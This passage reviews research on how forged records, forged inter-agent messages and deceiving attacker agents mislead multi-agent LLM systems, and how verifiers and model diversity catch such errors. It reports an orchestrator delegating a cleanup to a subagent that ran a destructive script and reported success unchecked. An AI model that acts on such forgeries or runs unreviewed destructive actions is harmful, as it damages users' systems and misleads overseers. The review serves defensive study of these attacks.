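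Shared blind spots may well not explain why the attacks worked, but similar results across three same-model pipelines can't rule them out. Each pipeline had ten copies of one model, so any harm from sharing weights would have affected all three. Only a pipeline with a mix of models could show how large that harm is. Some of the attacks also bypassed the checkers' judgement. In one, the attacker forged verdicts from the reviewer and the critic, and the attack counted as successful if the orchestrator acted on them without verifying them, however skilled the real reviewer was.

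Cryptographic signatures address that kind of forgery without changing the model. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) reports that signing messages and recording their origin reduced the success rate of attacks between agents from 31% to 2.8% in a six-agent system. The 31% combines the highest rates observed on three different models, so it doesn't measure the effect of shared weights. The size of the reduction is also surprising, because the attacks include a compromised agent that puts instructions into its own reports. Such an agent can sign those reports with a valid key, so the orchestrator would still need some way to check their content.

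## Experiments with strong orchestrators and weaker subagents

Unlike most of these single-model experiments, Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, kept a strong orchestrator and varied the subagent model. They tested two commercial products, Claude Code and Codex, and a 200-line reference system of their own. When the orchestrator delegated reading to a weaker model, the system accepted forged records far more often than when it delegated to a copy of itself, so mixing models made these systems less safe. But the experiments don't cover the cases where copies of a strong model are most likely to fail together.

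### A forged record in a folder

The 180 test facts come from invented stories, so a model can't rely on anything it learned in training. In one story, Kessa Lorn designs a compact and Kessa Cole surveys a nearby road, and the question is who designed the compact. Both names appear in the text, so recognizing a name isn't enough to answer correctly. A folder of files contains a genuine record that supports the right answer, and the researchers add a forged record alongside it that supports the wrong one.

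Most of the forgeries have two flaws that a careful reader can notice. They have an earlier date than the record they claim to correct, and they lack the accession line, a catalogue entry that every genuine record has. The main types are:

- a correction, which is a notice that someone has amended the earlier record;
- a gloss, which is a signed note from a "senior archivist" claiming that people have misread the record;
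- volume, which is several later sources that all repeat the false version;
- a stacked forgery, which combines the other three as five documents in a folder of 35;
- a clean correction, which is a correction without the two flaws.

Wang and Mannby also tried an explicit instruction addressed to automated readers, and the agents resisted it in every system where they tested it. The forgeries that worked resemble the false notice period in the contracts example more than the planted line about the customer list. They contain no commands, so training an agent to ignore commands in files does not help it resist them.

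An agent makes a harmful revision if it answers a question correctly in a control run without the forgery but gives the forger's answer when the forgery is in the folder. This definition excludes errors that come only from misunderstanding the story.

In Claude Code, the orchestrator was Claude Opus 5 and the weaker subagent was Claude Haiku 4.5. In Codex, the orchestrator was GPT-5.6 Sol and the subagent was GPT-5.6 Terra. The reference system used three orchestrators (Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5) with several smaller models. To ensure delegation, the researchers removed Opus's file tools in Claude Code and instructed Sol to delegate in Codex. They didn't change the products' code or built-in prompts. In everyday use, an orchestrator can usually open a file itself if a report looks odd, so the results describe jobs in which the orchestrator doesn't check the files.

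### Who does the reading

The table gives the number of harmful revisions in the conditions where Wang and Mannby tested both kinds of subagent.

| System and forgery | Orchestrator alone | Weaker model alone | Orchestrator with weaker subagent | Orchestrator with same-model subagent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, gloss | 1/180 | 22/180 | 20/180 | 0/180 |
| Claude Code, stacked | 1/180 | 136/180 | 75/180 | 0/180 |
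| Codex, gloss | 0/180 | 58/180 | 44/180 | 1/180 |
| Reference system, volume | 0/540 | Not reported | 553/900 | 11/540 |

The strong model did almost as well delegating to copies of itself as it did working alone, so delegation alone doesn't cause most of the harm. Delegating to the weaker model was also harmless when the folder contained no forgery, with no errors on 180 facts in either product.

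Six of the 11 harmful revisions in the reference system came from GPT-5.5 with a GPT-5.5 subagent, four from Opus 4.6 with itself and one from Sonnet 4.6 with itself. The same three orchestrators made none when they read the files alone. Delegating to a copy therefore probably causes some harmful revisions, though far fewer than delegating to a weaker model. Wang and Mannby treat the rate as unchanged, but if delegating to a copy had no effect, all 11 differences between the two setups would go in the same direction only about once in a thousand times.

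The 553 come from five pairs, with 180 facts each:

| Orchestrator | Weaker subagent | Harmful revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-20b | 148/180 |
| Opus 4.6 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 118/180 |
| Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o mini | 98/180 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o mini | 97/180 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5 nano | 92/180 |

As orchestrators, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 got practically the same result with the same subagent. Wang and Mannby write that harm rises steadily as the subagent gets weaker. This is doubtful if "weaker" refers to general ability, because the worst results came from gpt-oss-20b, which is newer and generally more capable than GPT-3.5 Turbo.

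Four of the five pairs put an OpenAI model under a Claude orchestrator, a mix that a developer looking for diversity might choose. These pairs did no better than the fifth, which used only OpenAI models. This doesn't show that diversity is useless, because every subagent that differed from its orchestrator was also weaker, and no arm paired two different strong models. The experiments therefore measured the loss from using a weak reader, which a developer faces when the only alternative model within budget is a cheap one.

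This also qualifies Wang's conclusion in *PlanFlip* that a mix of models is "a security prerequisite". When one subagent does all the reading, the system resembles those that a single failure can compromise, and its security depends most on the weakest reader.

How close the whole system's failure rate comes to the subagent model's own depends on the forgery. With the gloss, Claude Code's failure rate was within about one percentage point of Haiku's, and Codex's was within eight points of Terra's. With the stacked forgery, Haiku alone failed on 76% of facts and the whole system on 42%. Opus may have rejected some of Haiku's bad reports, or Haiku may have read more carefully with a brief that Opus had written. Both are possible because the subagent's brief asked it to summarize the files, while a model working alone had to choose between two names. The researchers could match the two briefs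 only in their reference system.

### Where the cheaper reader comes from

Wang and Mannby say that each product starts the cheaper subagent by default, but this is no longer true of Claude Code. In October 2025 its product manager, Catherine Wu, announced that Haiku 4.5 now ran Explore, the built-in subagent for searching code (statement reposted by the programmer Simon Willison). According to release notes from Anthropic (2026), Explore stopped using Haiku around the start of July 2026 and now inherits the main session's model, up to Opus. An Opus 5 session therefore starts Opus 5 searchers by default. Codex subagents also inherit their model, so both products now default to the setup in which the study found almost no harm.

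Users who follow the companies' advice on cost can still recreate the riskier setup from the experiment. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains how to put Explore back on Haiku. OpenAI suggests Terra for read-heavy scans and reviews of large files. It also calls Terra well suited to parallel agents that return condensed findings to the main agent, which is nearly the same job as in the experiment. Terra is not weak by the standards of a year ago. In a guide for developers, OpenAI writes that Terra and Luna can often perform about as well as GPT-5.4 if they get more computing time. Terra still accepted the gloss on 58 of 180 facts, while Sol accepted it on none.

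### Forgeries that fooled the strong model too

The same-model results look like good news for same-model chains, but Wang and Mannby ran that arm only with forgeries that the orchestrator nearly always caught when it read the files alone. A copy of a model that catches a forgery will usually catch it too. To find a shared blind spot, one has to look at the forgeries that the strong model accepts, and there were several:

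| System and forgery | Orchestrator alone | Orchestrator with weaker subagent | Orchestrator with same-model subagent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference system, stacked | 27/180 | 149/180 | Not run |
| Claude Code, correction | 31/180 | 128/180 | Not run |
| Codex, stacked | 99/180 | 122/180 | Not run |
| Codex, correction | 172/180 | 180/180 | Not run |
| Claude Code, clean correction | 175/180 | 173/180 | Not run |
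| Codex, clean correction | 180/180 | 180/180 | Not run |

The paper's claim of almost no harm in over 1,000 direct trials is based on the four conditions in the earlier table, where orchestrators working alone made 2 harmful revisions in 1,080 trials. Across all the flawed forgeries, including the ones in this table, they made 331 in 1,980, or 17%. The researchers acknowledge this and limit their claim to forgeries that a careful reader would catch. They argue that where the orchestrator already fails alone, delegation can't turn a success into a failure. That limit is reasonable for their question about weak readers, but it means the results don't answer the question about copies.

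Sol accepted the flawed correction on 172 of 180 facts. A second Sol sent to read the same folder would very probably accept it too, so the orchestrating Sol would receive a report that matches what it would probably have concluded itself. Nobody has run this test, but the published rates allow an estimate. In Codex, Sol's failure rates on the five forgeries were 96% for the correction, 100% for the clean correction, 55% for the stacked forgery, and 0% for both the gloss and volume. If the five arrive equally often, Sol fails half the time. By Eckhardt and Lee's formula, two copies that read the folder separately would both fail at least 44% of the time, compared with 25% if their failures were independent. A forgery that fooled one copy would fool the other at least 88% of the time. Without the clean corrections, that figure is still 81%.

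The numbers depend on the researchers' mix of forgeries, so they don't predict what a real attacker would achieve. They do show how much a strong model's failures can cluster around particular kinds of forgery. Sol is almost never fooled by an archivist's note but almost always fooled by a notice of correction, and there is no reason to expect a copy of Sol to behave differently.

Using a weaker model from the same family didn't help with this weakness. With Terra as the reader, harm from the correction rose from 172 to 180, and harm from the stacked forgery rose from 99 to 122. Opus 5 might have helped, since it accepted the flawed correction on only 31 facts and the stacked forgery on only one. This is the study's strongest hint that a different model can compensate for a strong model's weakness, but it is only a hint because Opus ran in a different product and no arm used it as Sol's subagent.

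Opus and Sol both accepted the clean forged corrections almost every time. These forgeries have the right kind of date and a catalogue line, so they look like ordinary amendments, and believing them is arguably the sensible response to the folder's contents. No other model would do much better without a source outside the folder, such as the person who supposedly issued the correction.

### Whether the same facts cause failures

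Wang and Mannby also checked whether the whole system fails on the same facts as the weaker model alone. The number of shared failures expected by chance is the product of their failure counts divided by 180. For the gloss in Claude Code, that is 22 × 20 / 180, or 2.4.

| System and forgery | Facts the weaker model failed alone | Of these, the system also failed | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
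| Claude Code, gloss | 22 | 5 | 2.4 |
| Codex, gloss | 58 | 20 | 14.2 |
| Claude Code, stacked | 136 | 57 | 56.7 |

Only the Codex result was statistically significant, and only barely (p = 0.04). The systems also failed on 15, 24 and 18 facts that the weaker model had handled correctly on its own.

The test can't show whether the orchestrator and subagent have different blind spots, because it doesn't compare their failures. There were hardly enough failures to compare, since the orchestrators working alone failed on at most one fact in each of these conditions. The test is more like rerunning the weaker model with different instructions and having an orchestrator review the result. The low overlap in failures suggests that which facts fail is largely a matter of luck.

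In the Gray Swan competition, by contrast, attacks that had worked on a Claude or GPT model worked again at least half the time. Competition entries differed in wording and strategy, whereas each type of forgery here follows a single pattern with the names changed, so the 180 facts are similar in difficulty. Difficulty varies much more between types of forgery, as Sol's results show. A second Haiku might therefore catch a good share of the first one's lapses on an archivist's note, even though a second Sol would be almost no use against a notice of correction.

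Luck also affects the other results. In repeated measurements of the same fact, the two results disagreed in 13.0% of 3,652 pairs, and the researchers warn that this variation is larger than ordinary sampling error. By Eckhardt and Lee's formula, a second identical run would reduce failures by half the disagreement rate, so counting a failure only when both runs failed would have lowered the failure rate by about 6.5 percentage points on average. With this much noise, a difference like 20 against 22 means very little, but the difference between 75 and 0 is far too large for noise to explain.

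### What the report leaves out

Claude Code gives researchers access to the subagent's report, so Wang and Mannby could read what Haiku told Opus. When Opus opened the stacked forgery itself, it noted the missing catalogue line or other signs of doubtful origin in all 180 runs and accepted the claim once. Haiku reported the problem in only 96 of 180 runs.

The omission of the warning explains only part of the problem. Opus gave the forger's answer 54 times out of 84 (64%) when Haiku's report left the warning out, but it still did so 21 times out of 96 (22%) when the report included it. It almost never made this mistake when it read the original. With the gloss, a warning in the report made no clear difference, as harm followed 4 of the 55 reports that had one and 16 of the 125 that didn't.

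The label on a message also affects how much a model trusts it. In a separate test, orchestrators accepted the same false report 102 times out of 120 when it arrived as a subagent's result, but 18 times out of 39 when it arrived as a message from a peer.

The researchers suspect that an orchestrator loses the occasion to verify when it delegates. Opus averaged 6.3 rounds of tool calls when it read the stacked folder itself and 3.2 when it delegated. The attack didn't work in a code repository, where a simple text search can check a claim. The idea is plausible, but the Claude Code experiment can't test it well, because the researchers had removed Opus's file tools, which left it unable to check. They acknowledge that a proper test would keep the delegation and either force or forbid one look at the original record.

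The effect appeared in other kinds of folder, though the samples were small. With the stacked forgery in an issue tracker, a lab notebook and a policy archive, models that read the files themselves made no errors in 59 trials. When they delegated the reading, they made 8, 10 and 14 errors respectively, in 20 trials each.

### Five aggregators and a deceived worker

Another simulation gave the orchestrator no access to the evidence. An attacker agent argued with a worker until the worker adopted a false answer. The worker then wrote a report to an aggregator, which made the final decision without seeing the argument or the original text. The aggregators, from three developers, were Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

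The aggregators made no errors in 780 trials with an honest worker, but they repeated the worker's error in 751 of the 757 cases where the attacker had deceived it. The rate was at least 98% for every aggregator, so switching to another developer's model made no practical difference. Once a verifier supplied the original text, the aggregators made no errors in 780 trials, even though the workers were deceived as often as before.

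A careful human with the same report would make the same 751 errors, because the facts are invented, the question has two possible answers, and the only information available points to the wrong one. Gullibility therefore seems too harsh a word for them. With real facts, an aggregator could sometimes contradict the report using what it learned in training, and a different model might have learned something the first didn't. But many details in an agent's work, such as a file's contents or an email address, are as absent from a model's training as the Velra compact.

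The perfect score with the original text also makes the remedy look easier than it is, because the aggregator received the true record already identified as the source. In the folder experiments, the true record was next to a forgery that claimed to replace it, and Sol chose the forgery on 172 of 180 facts. Access to evidence works very well when the system can tell which document is the original, but if an attacker can write to the same folder, the agent first has to determine which one that is.

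Another simulation supports the same remedy and has the same limitation. In it, thirteen models faced false claims from a supposed expert who cited a source. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave in on 112 of 180 questions and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 179 when they could not see the original passage. When the models could see it, only GPT-3.5 Turbo gave in, on 90 of 180.

In the simulations, which agent was weakest also depended on the form of the falsehood. Across 18 models, those that most readily accepted a forged document tended to best resist a peer's bare assertion (rank correlation −0.76). Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol always accepted the document and never accepted the assertion. Llama-3.3-70B, a much weaker model, accepted the document 5% of the time and the assertion 13%. These models had no folder to search, unlike the orchestrators that caught forgeries on disk. A developer choosing a reader therefore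 has to consider what form a falsehood will take, as well as how the models rank in general ability.

### When the subagent has already acted

Access to the original is less useful if the subagent can act before anyone looks. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes a case with MiniMax-M3 as the orchestrator in OpenClaw. A user asked it to free disk space with an installed cache-cleaning tool, whose script offered a "safe mode" but contained destructive commands. The researchers had mislabelled the available subagents to make the older MiniMax-M2.5 appear to be a frontier model. The orchestrator listed the script's folder without opening the script, then gave the whole job to that subagent. The subagent read the script, ran it, and reported that it had recovered 476 MB. The orchestrator accepted the report without asking any other agent to check it.

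This case shows both kinds of failure. The subagent had the script but missed the danger, and the orchestrator could have read the script but relied on the label and the report instead. The damage was minor because the script only deleted a cache of software packages that can be downloaded again. In another case from the same work, a later check contradicted the subagent but could only describe the change, not undo it, so a check has to come before the action to prevent damage.

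### Telling the checker to be suspicious

The most direct evidence on per-hop scepticism comes from a small test that Wang and Mannby ran in a working agent system. Without a defence, the system made harmful revisions on 15 of 40 facts. They then tried three changes:

| Defence | Harmful revisions |
|---|---|
| None | 15/40 |
| A verifier that makes the subagent quote the original record | 3/40 |
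| A verifier told only that the folder may be unreliable | 1/40 |
| An orchestrator told to read the record itself | 0/40 |

A general warning, with no hint of what to look for, removed nearly all the harm. The suspicious verifier failed on 1 fact and the one that demands a quotation failed on 3, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.63), so there is no reason here to prefer one over the other. With 40 facts per arm, their true failure rates could be as high as 13% and 20% respectively, which would still be clear improvements on 15 in 40 (38%).

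Wang and Mannby don't say which model ran the verifier, a serious omission because the meaning of the result depends on it. If it was the weaker model, a change of prompt made a model that had read poorly read carefully, which would be strong evidence for prompt diversity. If it was the orchestrator's model, the improvement may come mainly from having a strong model read the evidence, as in the arm where the orchestrator read the record itself. If it was a third model, the choice of model may also have contributed. The result shows that a sceptical check can work, but it doesn't show that a copy of the orchestrator can do the checking.

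The researchers conclude that suspicion alone is enough in this setting, but that seems right only because the forgeries had flaws a suspicious reader could find. An aggregator that sees only a deceived worker's report won't learn who designed the compact, however suspicious it is. In a separate simulation with three models, a verifier that quoted the source reduced harm to zero for all three. A verifier that only asserted the right answer did the same for two of them but was less effective for GPT-4o mini.

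Experience with ordinary quality checks fits the result. An engineer at Anthropic who built a system for long programming jobs found it far easier to tune a separate evaluator to be sceptical than to make a model critical of its own work. Without that tuning, the separate evaluator still tended to be generous to text from a language model.

Real archives contain genuine corrections, and a verifier told to distrust the folder may reject those along with the forgeries. Wang and Mannby measured how many forgeries the suspicious verifier let through, but not how many genuine corrections it would have rejected.

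## Review experiments: fresh context, new prompt or another model

Wang and Mannby's suspicious verifier caught nearly every forgery, but we don't know which model it ran on, so we can't tell whether the warning or the model was responsible. These explanations are easier to separate in experiments on ordinary review, where a model checks code, a document or an answer for mistakes and researchers change the reviewer's session, instructions or model.

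Some of these experiments used mistakes that researchers had planted, and others used mistakes that models had made themselves. None used text written to deceive the reviewer, so the results show how often two reviewers miss the same mistake, not how often the same deceptive text would fool both.

### Thirty pieces of work with planted errors

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) used ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all written by Claude Opus 4.6 according to Song's run logs. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in total, such as a wrong fact, a contradiction or a missing function.

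Ten review set-ups were run for 90 sessions each, 900 in total. In four of them, Opus reviewed its own work, either in the conversation that had produced it or in a new session. In the other six, the reviewer was GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Flash, with or without the user's original request. Software matched each reviewer's findings to the planted errors.

Song measured overlap by dividing the number of findings that two reviews shared by the number that either of them made.

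| Two reviews compared | Findings shared |
|---|---|
| Opus, both in the original conversation | 62% |
| Opus, both in new sessions | 52% |
| GPT-5.4, both in new sessions | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, both in new sessions | 55% |
| Opus in the original conversation and Opus in a new session | 60% |
| Opus and GPT-5.4 | 46% |
| Opus and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37% |

Giving Opus a new session and withholding the original request hardly changed which errors it found. Changing the model had a larger effect. Some of that effect may come from unequal ability, because two reviewers that find different numbers of errors can't overlap completely. On average, Opus found 27% of the planted errors in a new session and GPT-5.4 found 38%. Even if GPT-5.4 had found every error that Opus did, only 71% of the errors found by either model would have been found by both.

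### What a fresh session added

Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines the share of planted errors a reviewer finds with the share of its findings that match a planted error. Opus scored 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the original conversation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Song had earlier reported a clear advantage for the new session, but had tested only the first of three runs.

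Asking Opus to look again in the same conversation lowered its score to 21.7%, the only result significantly below that of a fresh session. A new session that also received the original request scored 23.8%. Having the request would help a reviewer notice an extra email address that the user never asked for, but it apparently doesn't help a reviewer find a wrong date in a tutorial.

This is a weak test of fresh-context review in an agent chain. Opus apparently planted the errors in separate sessions after writing the originals, so the reviewer in the original conversation had no earlier mistake of its own to defend. Its context also contained no attacker's text or justification for trusting it, the material a fresh session is supposed to remove. Because Opus came up with the planted errors itself, the experiment probably leaves out mistakes that no copy of Opus would recognise, which may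 make same-model review look better than it is.

### A different reviewer or a better one

Pairs of reviews are closer to the situation of an orchestrator and a subagent that both read the same material. These are the results for reviewers that saw only the work itself:

| Pair of reviews | Planted errors found by at least one |
|---|---|
| Two by Opus | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| One by Opus, one by GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
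| Two by GPT-5.4 | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |

The mixed pair did significantly better than the two Opus reviews. It also beat the two GPT-5.4 reviews by about four percentage points on the same 145 errors, but that difference was not significant. Most of the improvement over the two Opus reviews could therefore come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer.

The individual counts also suggest that using different models may have reduced the shared misses a little, but that GPT-5.4's higher detection rate mattered more. In the mixed pair, Opus found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. If their misses were independent, both would have missed about 54 of the same errors. They actually missed 65, an excess of 11. The two Opus reviews both missed 86, compared with 71 or 76 under independence, depending on which of two weaker runs was the second review. That is an excess of 15 or 10.

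Song reports several problems with the data. Song discarded one run of 30 same-conversation reviews because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results files, and excluded 14 outside-model sessions that had crashed or returned unreadable output. No raw output survives for the remaining Opus reviews, so nobody can verify them. The number of errors Opus found varied widely across three runs (56, 37 and 29). The matching software may also have undercounted Opus's findings, because it looked for Korean keywords and 20 of the 30 Opus reviews in the first run were in English.

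The best choice of reviewer also depended on the type of work. On tutorials, all six outside set-ups beat all four Opus set-ups, with GPT-5.4 scoring up to 42.1% and Opus at most 24.5%. On code, Opus in a new session scored 40.7%, slightly above GPT-5.4's 37.2%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest reviewer, had no advantage over Opus overall. Outside models also sometimes reported real features or tools as non-existent, which accounted for about 7% of their false alarms. A subagent that made this mistake would block some legitimate orders.

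### Checking answers within and across model families

The effects of model difference and model ability are also hard to separate in a much larger experiment. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 open-weight models on nine benchmarks, including mathematics, logic puzzles and general knowledge. One model solved a problem, and either the same model or another one judged whether the answer was correct.

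The study's main measure, verifier gain, is the accuracy of the answers the verifier accepts minus the solver's overall accuracy. If a solver is right 60% of the time and 75% of the answers the verifier accepts are right, the gain is 15 percentage points. This approximates the improvement from having the solver retry until the verifier accepts an answer.

Models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more from checking those of other models in their family, and most from checking those of models in other families. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or others in their family. Across families, verifiers accepted more wrong answers when the solver's text resembled what they would have written. When a verifier's average log-likelihood for the text rose by 0.1 per token, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose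 by about 4.6 percentage points, and the gain from checking fell by about 1.8.

One explanation is that some models already check their work while solving a problem, so a second look by the same model adds less. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in 1 to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The explanation probably applies to most current agents, since they reason before they act.

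However, the averages don't compare solvers of equal ability. When a strong model checks its own answers, the only mistakes to catch are ones that were hard for it to avoid, and its high accuracy leaves little room for improvement. When it checks other families, some of the solvers are much weaker and make more obvious mistakes. The families also weren't entirely separate, because all the DeepSeek models were retrained versions of Qwen. The results favour a verifier from another family, but they don't show how much of the gain comes from the difference in family.

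Verification helped more with mathematics and logic puzzles than with factual recall, where a verifier needs the same knowledge as the solver.

### Errors that a verifier keeps accepting

A verifier from another developer can still miss many mistakes. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) had OpenAI models judge Qwen2.5 models' solutions to mathematical problems without seeing the right answers. They define the blind spot as the share of the solver's wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

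With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the blind spot grew from 12% for the smallest Qwen model to 55% for the one with 14 billion parameters, and was about as large for the other two largest models. Rajput and colleagues attribute this to stronger models making subtler mistakes. On harder problems, with a 7-billion-parameter solver, GPT-4o-mini accepted 42% of wrong answers, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini accepted only 5 to 9%. All these pairs combined models from different developers, and the verifier's ability still made a large difference.

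GPT-4.1 was better at detecting errors, but it also rejected roughly one correct answer in seven. It rejected 46% of all answers, although only 39% were wrong. In an agent chain, these false rejections would lead to needless refusals or extra work for whoever handles the objections.

Rajput and colleagues also show why a verifier can't measure how many errors it misses. In one test, they repeatedly retrained the solver on corrections of answers that the verifier, GPT-4o-mini, had rejected. Based on the verifier's verdicts, about 3% of the answers delivered to users were wrong throughout, but the true figure ranged from 14 to 32%. The retraining had made the solver worse. This was a single training run, but the gap is too large to be a quirk of that run. A developer who judges a same-model chain by how rarely the subagents object could be misled in the same way.

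They expect a verifier to have larger blind spots when its training history is similar to the solver's, but they didn't test this on real models.

### New instructions for the same model

Prompt diversity is cheaper than adding another model, but there is less evidence about it. The most informative experiment is by Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, who gave models 300 claims with a fixed packet of evidence for each. In the simple set-up, a judge reads the packet and gives a verdict. In the other, which they call a Tribunal, the work has several steps:

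1. Two agents separately propose quotations that support or refute the claim.
2. Software checks that each quotation is in the packet.
3. An auditor decides what each quotation shows, without knowing who proposed it or for which side.
4. Fixed rules turn the auditor's decisions into a verdict, or into no verdict if the evidence falls short.

They measured the overlap in errors with a simpler form of Goel and colleagues' κ, where 0 again means as much overlap as accuracy alone would produce.

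| Set-ups compared | Overlap in errors |
|---|---|
| Qwen 9B judge and a vote of five readings by that judge | 0.83 |
| Qwen 27B judge and Gemma 31B judge | 0.78 |
| Qwen 9B judge and a Tribunal of Qwen 9B agents | 0.65 |
| Qwen 9B judge and Qwen 27B judge | 0.52 |
| Qwen 27B judge and a Tribunal of Qwen 27B agents | 0.43 |

With the 27B model, switching to the Tribunal changed which claims were misjudged more than switching from Alibaba's Qwen to Google's Gemma did. With the 9B model, it changed them less. The 9B judge's errors had an overlap of 0.65 with the Tribunal's and 0.51 with the Gemma judge's. The comparison is imperfect because the Tribunal's results cover only the claims on which it reached a verdict, about half of the total. The Tribunal also changes more than the wording of a prompt, since it splits the task and hides information from the auditor. Still, the 27B result is good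 evidence that two copies of a model needn't make the same mistakes if they do different jobs.

That result is not dependable, though. In an earlier test, the same group used one 9B model in every role and took evidence from archived web pages. All 22 wrong Tribunal verdicts were on claims that the judge had also got wrong.

Despite less overlap, the Tribunal did no better than repetition for a similar amount of computing. The 9B judge was right on 186 claims. Taking a vote of five readings, with the evidence in a different order each time, raised that to 196. Letting the Tribunal overrule the judge whenever it reached a verdict raised it to 195.

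The auditor's model largely determined the outcome. Changing the agents that proposed quotations had about as much effect as reordering the evidence. Replacing the 27B Qwen auditor with Gemma did not reduce the overlap between the Tribunal's errors and the judge's. Replacing it with a 9B Qwen model lowered the overlap from 0.43 to 0.34, apparently because the smaller model was less cautious about reaching a verdict. Pavlíček and colleagues therefore advise choosing an auditor by how it behaves on similar evidence rather than by its size or developer.

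In the first of Song's two smaller experiments on prompts, three models audited two code libraries from the viewpoint of an attacker, a defender or an architect. Findings overlapped by 23% on average between viewpoints on the same model, and by 15% between models with the same viewpoint. Changing the viewpoint or the model seems to broaden what reviewers report, but nobody checked whether the reported flaws were real. Song also gives no overlap for two runs with the same model and viewpoint, so some of the variety may be random. One model reported nothing for one library under two of the viewpoints, which would also make the models look more different.

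The second result comes from a public set of 649 faulty answers by GPT-4 and Llama 2. Song compared two reviews by the same model, using differently worded prompts, with one review by that model and one by Claude 3 Opus. The mixed pair found only 0.5 percentage points more of the faulty answers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Rewording the prompt for the second review worked about as well as using a second model, though these models date from 2024 or earlier.

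*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tried three prompt variants, giving all nine models the same wording each time. With each variant, the nine models were still worth only about two independent votes. The experiment didn't test whether varying the prompt between judges would help.

In a company report, *Meta-Engineering Harnesses for AI-Native Software Production*, Sengupta, Briggs and Myshakivskyi (2026) describe giving similar models separate review roles, such as security and architecture. They don't consider this true independence, but they say that it "changes the inspected surface". They also have one agent write code and another write tests from the same specification, without showing the tester the code. In a payments project, the code passed every test but ignored deposits that customers had paid outside the payment system, because the specification didn't mention them. Better prompts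 or a different model for the tester might not have helped, since both agents relied on the same incomplete specification.

None of these experiments tests prompt diversity under attack. In the attack tests, a warning or a policy in the prompt sometimes helped a great deal, but the researchers didn't report how many of the attacks that beat one prompt also beat another. A developer would need that figure to estimate how often two differently prompted copies fail together.

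### How a copy can catch what the first one missed

*VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case for same-model verification. In its system, a model attempts a long office or programming task ten times. The same model then checks the attempts, without access to the right answers, and produces a final version. Compared with a single attempt, this raised Claude Opus 4.8's average score across five benchmarks by 6.4 points and Gemini 3.5 Flash's by 6.2.

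They attribute the improvement to differences between doing the work and checking it. The verifier has a narrower task, so it can concentrate on one claim at a time. It sees several attempts, so a disagreement between them reveals an alternative that a single attempt might have missed. It can also look for new evidence by opening a source file or redoing a calculation. The original agent had the same tools but no particular reason to use them on that claim. The verifier also has written instructions about common mistakes, such as using an outdated version of a report.

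The results for Opus 4.8 show how much some of these parts contribute:

| Set-up | Average score |
|---|---|
| Single attempt | 49.6 |
| Majority vote of ten attempts | 50.4 |
| Verifier with the files and tools, but no set procedure or instructions on common mistakes | 53.1 |
| Full system without the instructions on common mistakes | 53.8 |
| Full system with all the checking in one context | 55.3 |
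| Full system | 56.1 |

A copy that could open the files and correct the work added much more than copies that only voted, which added little. The written instructions added 2.3 points, further evidence that prompts matter when the model stays the same. Separate contexts for the two main kinds of check added only 0.8 points. Zhang and colleagues never used a different model as the verifier, so we can't tell from the table whether one would have done better.

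On one benchmark, they also compared 1,692 claims across ten attempts by Opus. When the attempts disagreed, at least one was right 74% of the time, but the most common answer was right only 47%. A verifier that checks the evidence can therefore recover answers that a vote would discard. When all ten attempts agreed, they were wrong 34% of the time, including cases where every attempt overlooked a requirement. Choosing the best attempt improved scores by 6.1 points on tasks where the attempts disagreed and by 0.6 points where they agreed.

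This matches the distinction between mistakes that arise in one run and mistakes that come from the model. Repeated attempts expose the first kind, but a chain in which each subagent does its job once has no repeated attempts to compare. To catch the second kind, the verifier has to flag an answer that every copy of the model accepts.

Zhang and colleagues gave one part of the system that job. It never rejected a claim that all ten attempts got right, but it approved some shared mistakes. In about 70% of those cases, it had checked a correct intermediate result, and the mistake was in a later step.

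The model got better at this after studying its failures on practice tasks and writing its own instructions. On one benchmark, those instructions raised its score on new tasks by 11 points compared with no instructions. On both benchmarks where the researchers tried this method, the instructions included a warning not to treat a recalculation as confirmation just because it matched the other attempts. But the model could see a grader's verdicts when it wrote the instructions, so it needed outside help to know which shared answers were wrong.
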